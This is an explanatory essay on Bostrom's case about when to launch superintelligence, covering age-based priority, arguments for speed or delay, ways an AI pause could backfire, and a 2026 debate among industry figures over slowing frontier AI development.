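Old people have fewer years left, but they have already had more, so it is hard to say whether they are worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years so far.

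Others think a life is complete at about 70 and years after that add little. This "full cup" view gives priority to the young, who still have most of their normal lifespan to lose, so it favours a much longer delay. Bostrom suspects people find it appealing because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

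His case for priority depends on how people would fare without the launch. But if the launch fails, young children will have the shortest lives. Someone who judges a policy by its outcomes and gives priority to those whose lives go worst therefore has a reason for caution that this case leaves out.

### Defending speed for the sake of the living

Some people defend speed more firmly than Bostrom does. One argues that if 10^23 possible people all count, the eight billion who exist count for almost nothing, and that no acceptable morality can treat them that way. In this view, a government that stops companies from developing cures harms the patients who die as a result, much like someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint to prevent an operation.

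An opponent replied that slowing research is more like a scientist retiring a year before she would have discovered a cure. The disease kills the patients, who had no right to her discovery, whereas a factory that gives people cancer harms them. The surgeon comparison is stronger for a legal ban than for a company that chooses to wait. But it assumes the operation endangers only the patient, and a government may stop a surgeon whose operation might kill everyone in the city.

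The same defender admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. Someone can also reject the argument from 10^23 people and still favour delay, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. At 99% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile even by the break-even calculation if it cuts the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Critics also say that the case for speed neglects other ways to save people. Research on ageing might succeed without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a much longer wait, but he never estimates how likely it is. Others propose cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress and that very few people choose cryonics, even though it may already work. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which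 he sees as another reason to pause late instead of early.

### How pauses can go wrong

The models assume that someone can simply choose a launch date. In practice, nobody controls the pace of AI research, and attempts to slow it can have other effects. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- It could come too early, and people who think it achieved nothing might refuse to pause again when it would help.
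- Work could continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or in military projects exempt from the rules.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ends.
- The system that enforces the pause could become a tool of totalitarian control.
- A temporary pause could become permanent.

Bostrom suggests how the last of these could happen without anyone intending it. When the launch date arrives, people may decide "not today", like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may also tend to be healthy and not very old, so each new group has its own reasons to wait.

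One supporter of a pause called most of the list straw men. He granted that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but said one in 2026 probably would not. Others respond to the worry about secret work by noting that factories for advanced chips are much harder to hide than the programs that run on those chips.

Limiting chips would also slow progress even if algorithms kept improving. Suppose the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective each year. Effective computing power then grows 13.5-fold a year. If a treaty froze computing power at today's level, five years of progress at that rate would take almost 12. This partly addresses the worry about a sudden leap, provided that the treaty lasts and chip-makers do not stockpile chips for when it ends.

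Warnings can also backfire if nobody heeds them and no disaster follows, because the people who gave them will lose credibility. This is hard to avoid, because if the risk is 10%, people who correctly warn about it will look wrong nine times out of ten.

Bostrom finds a pause more attractive if the leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current leaders are only a few months apart, which leaves little time. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more danger of militarisation or of becoming permanent. A global ban with inspections could prevent secret or military work, but would increase the danger that nobody ever builds the technology. He sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed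 period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. He concludes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### The 2026 debate on pacing

In 2026, several people in and close to the AI industry called for slower progress. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay by six writers, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They wanted superintelligence to be developed over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, to give society time to solve the problems it brings. In September, Sloan's *pacing consensus* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no company had solved alignment well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards.

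The most prominent call to slow down came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whom Häggström had criticised, along with Bostrom, for wanting to press ahead. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He also described the harm of delay in personal terms. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that refusing to build it would deprive humanity of those benefits.

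According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. He was not asking for a halt. The break-even calculation gives a rough test of his claim. If the risk is 10%, a two-year delay has to remove about 1.4 percentage points, or a seventh of the risk, to offset the deaths during the delay. A large reduction would easily pass that test, even for someone who counts only people now alive.

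Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek wider cooperation. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported limits on China's access to advanced chips. His condition that China not overtake them raises another question about whose interests count, since a Chinese citizen has as much to lose from a catastrophe as an American and may see the condition as a demand that China stay behind.

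Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance.

Others agreed about the pace but did not want the industry to set it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He doubted that AI companies should be allowed to police themselves. Like Häggström's demand for consent, his objection is to who decides, and it would apply even if Amodei had chosen the right speed.

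In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, but depends on how developers build and test their systems and how societies govern them. If he is right, no single figure for the risk can settle whether to wait. A year's delay could be worth far more than the lives lost by waiting if developers used it to make their systems safer, but it would save few people or none if they left the risk unchanged.
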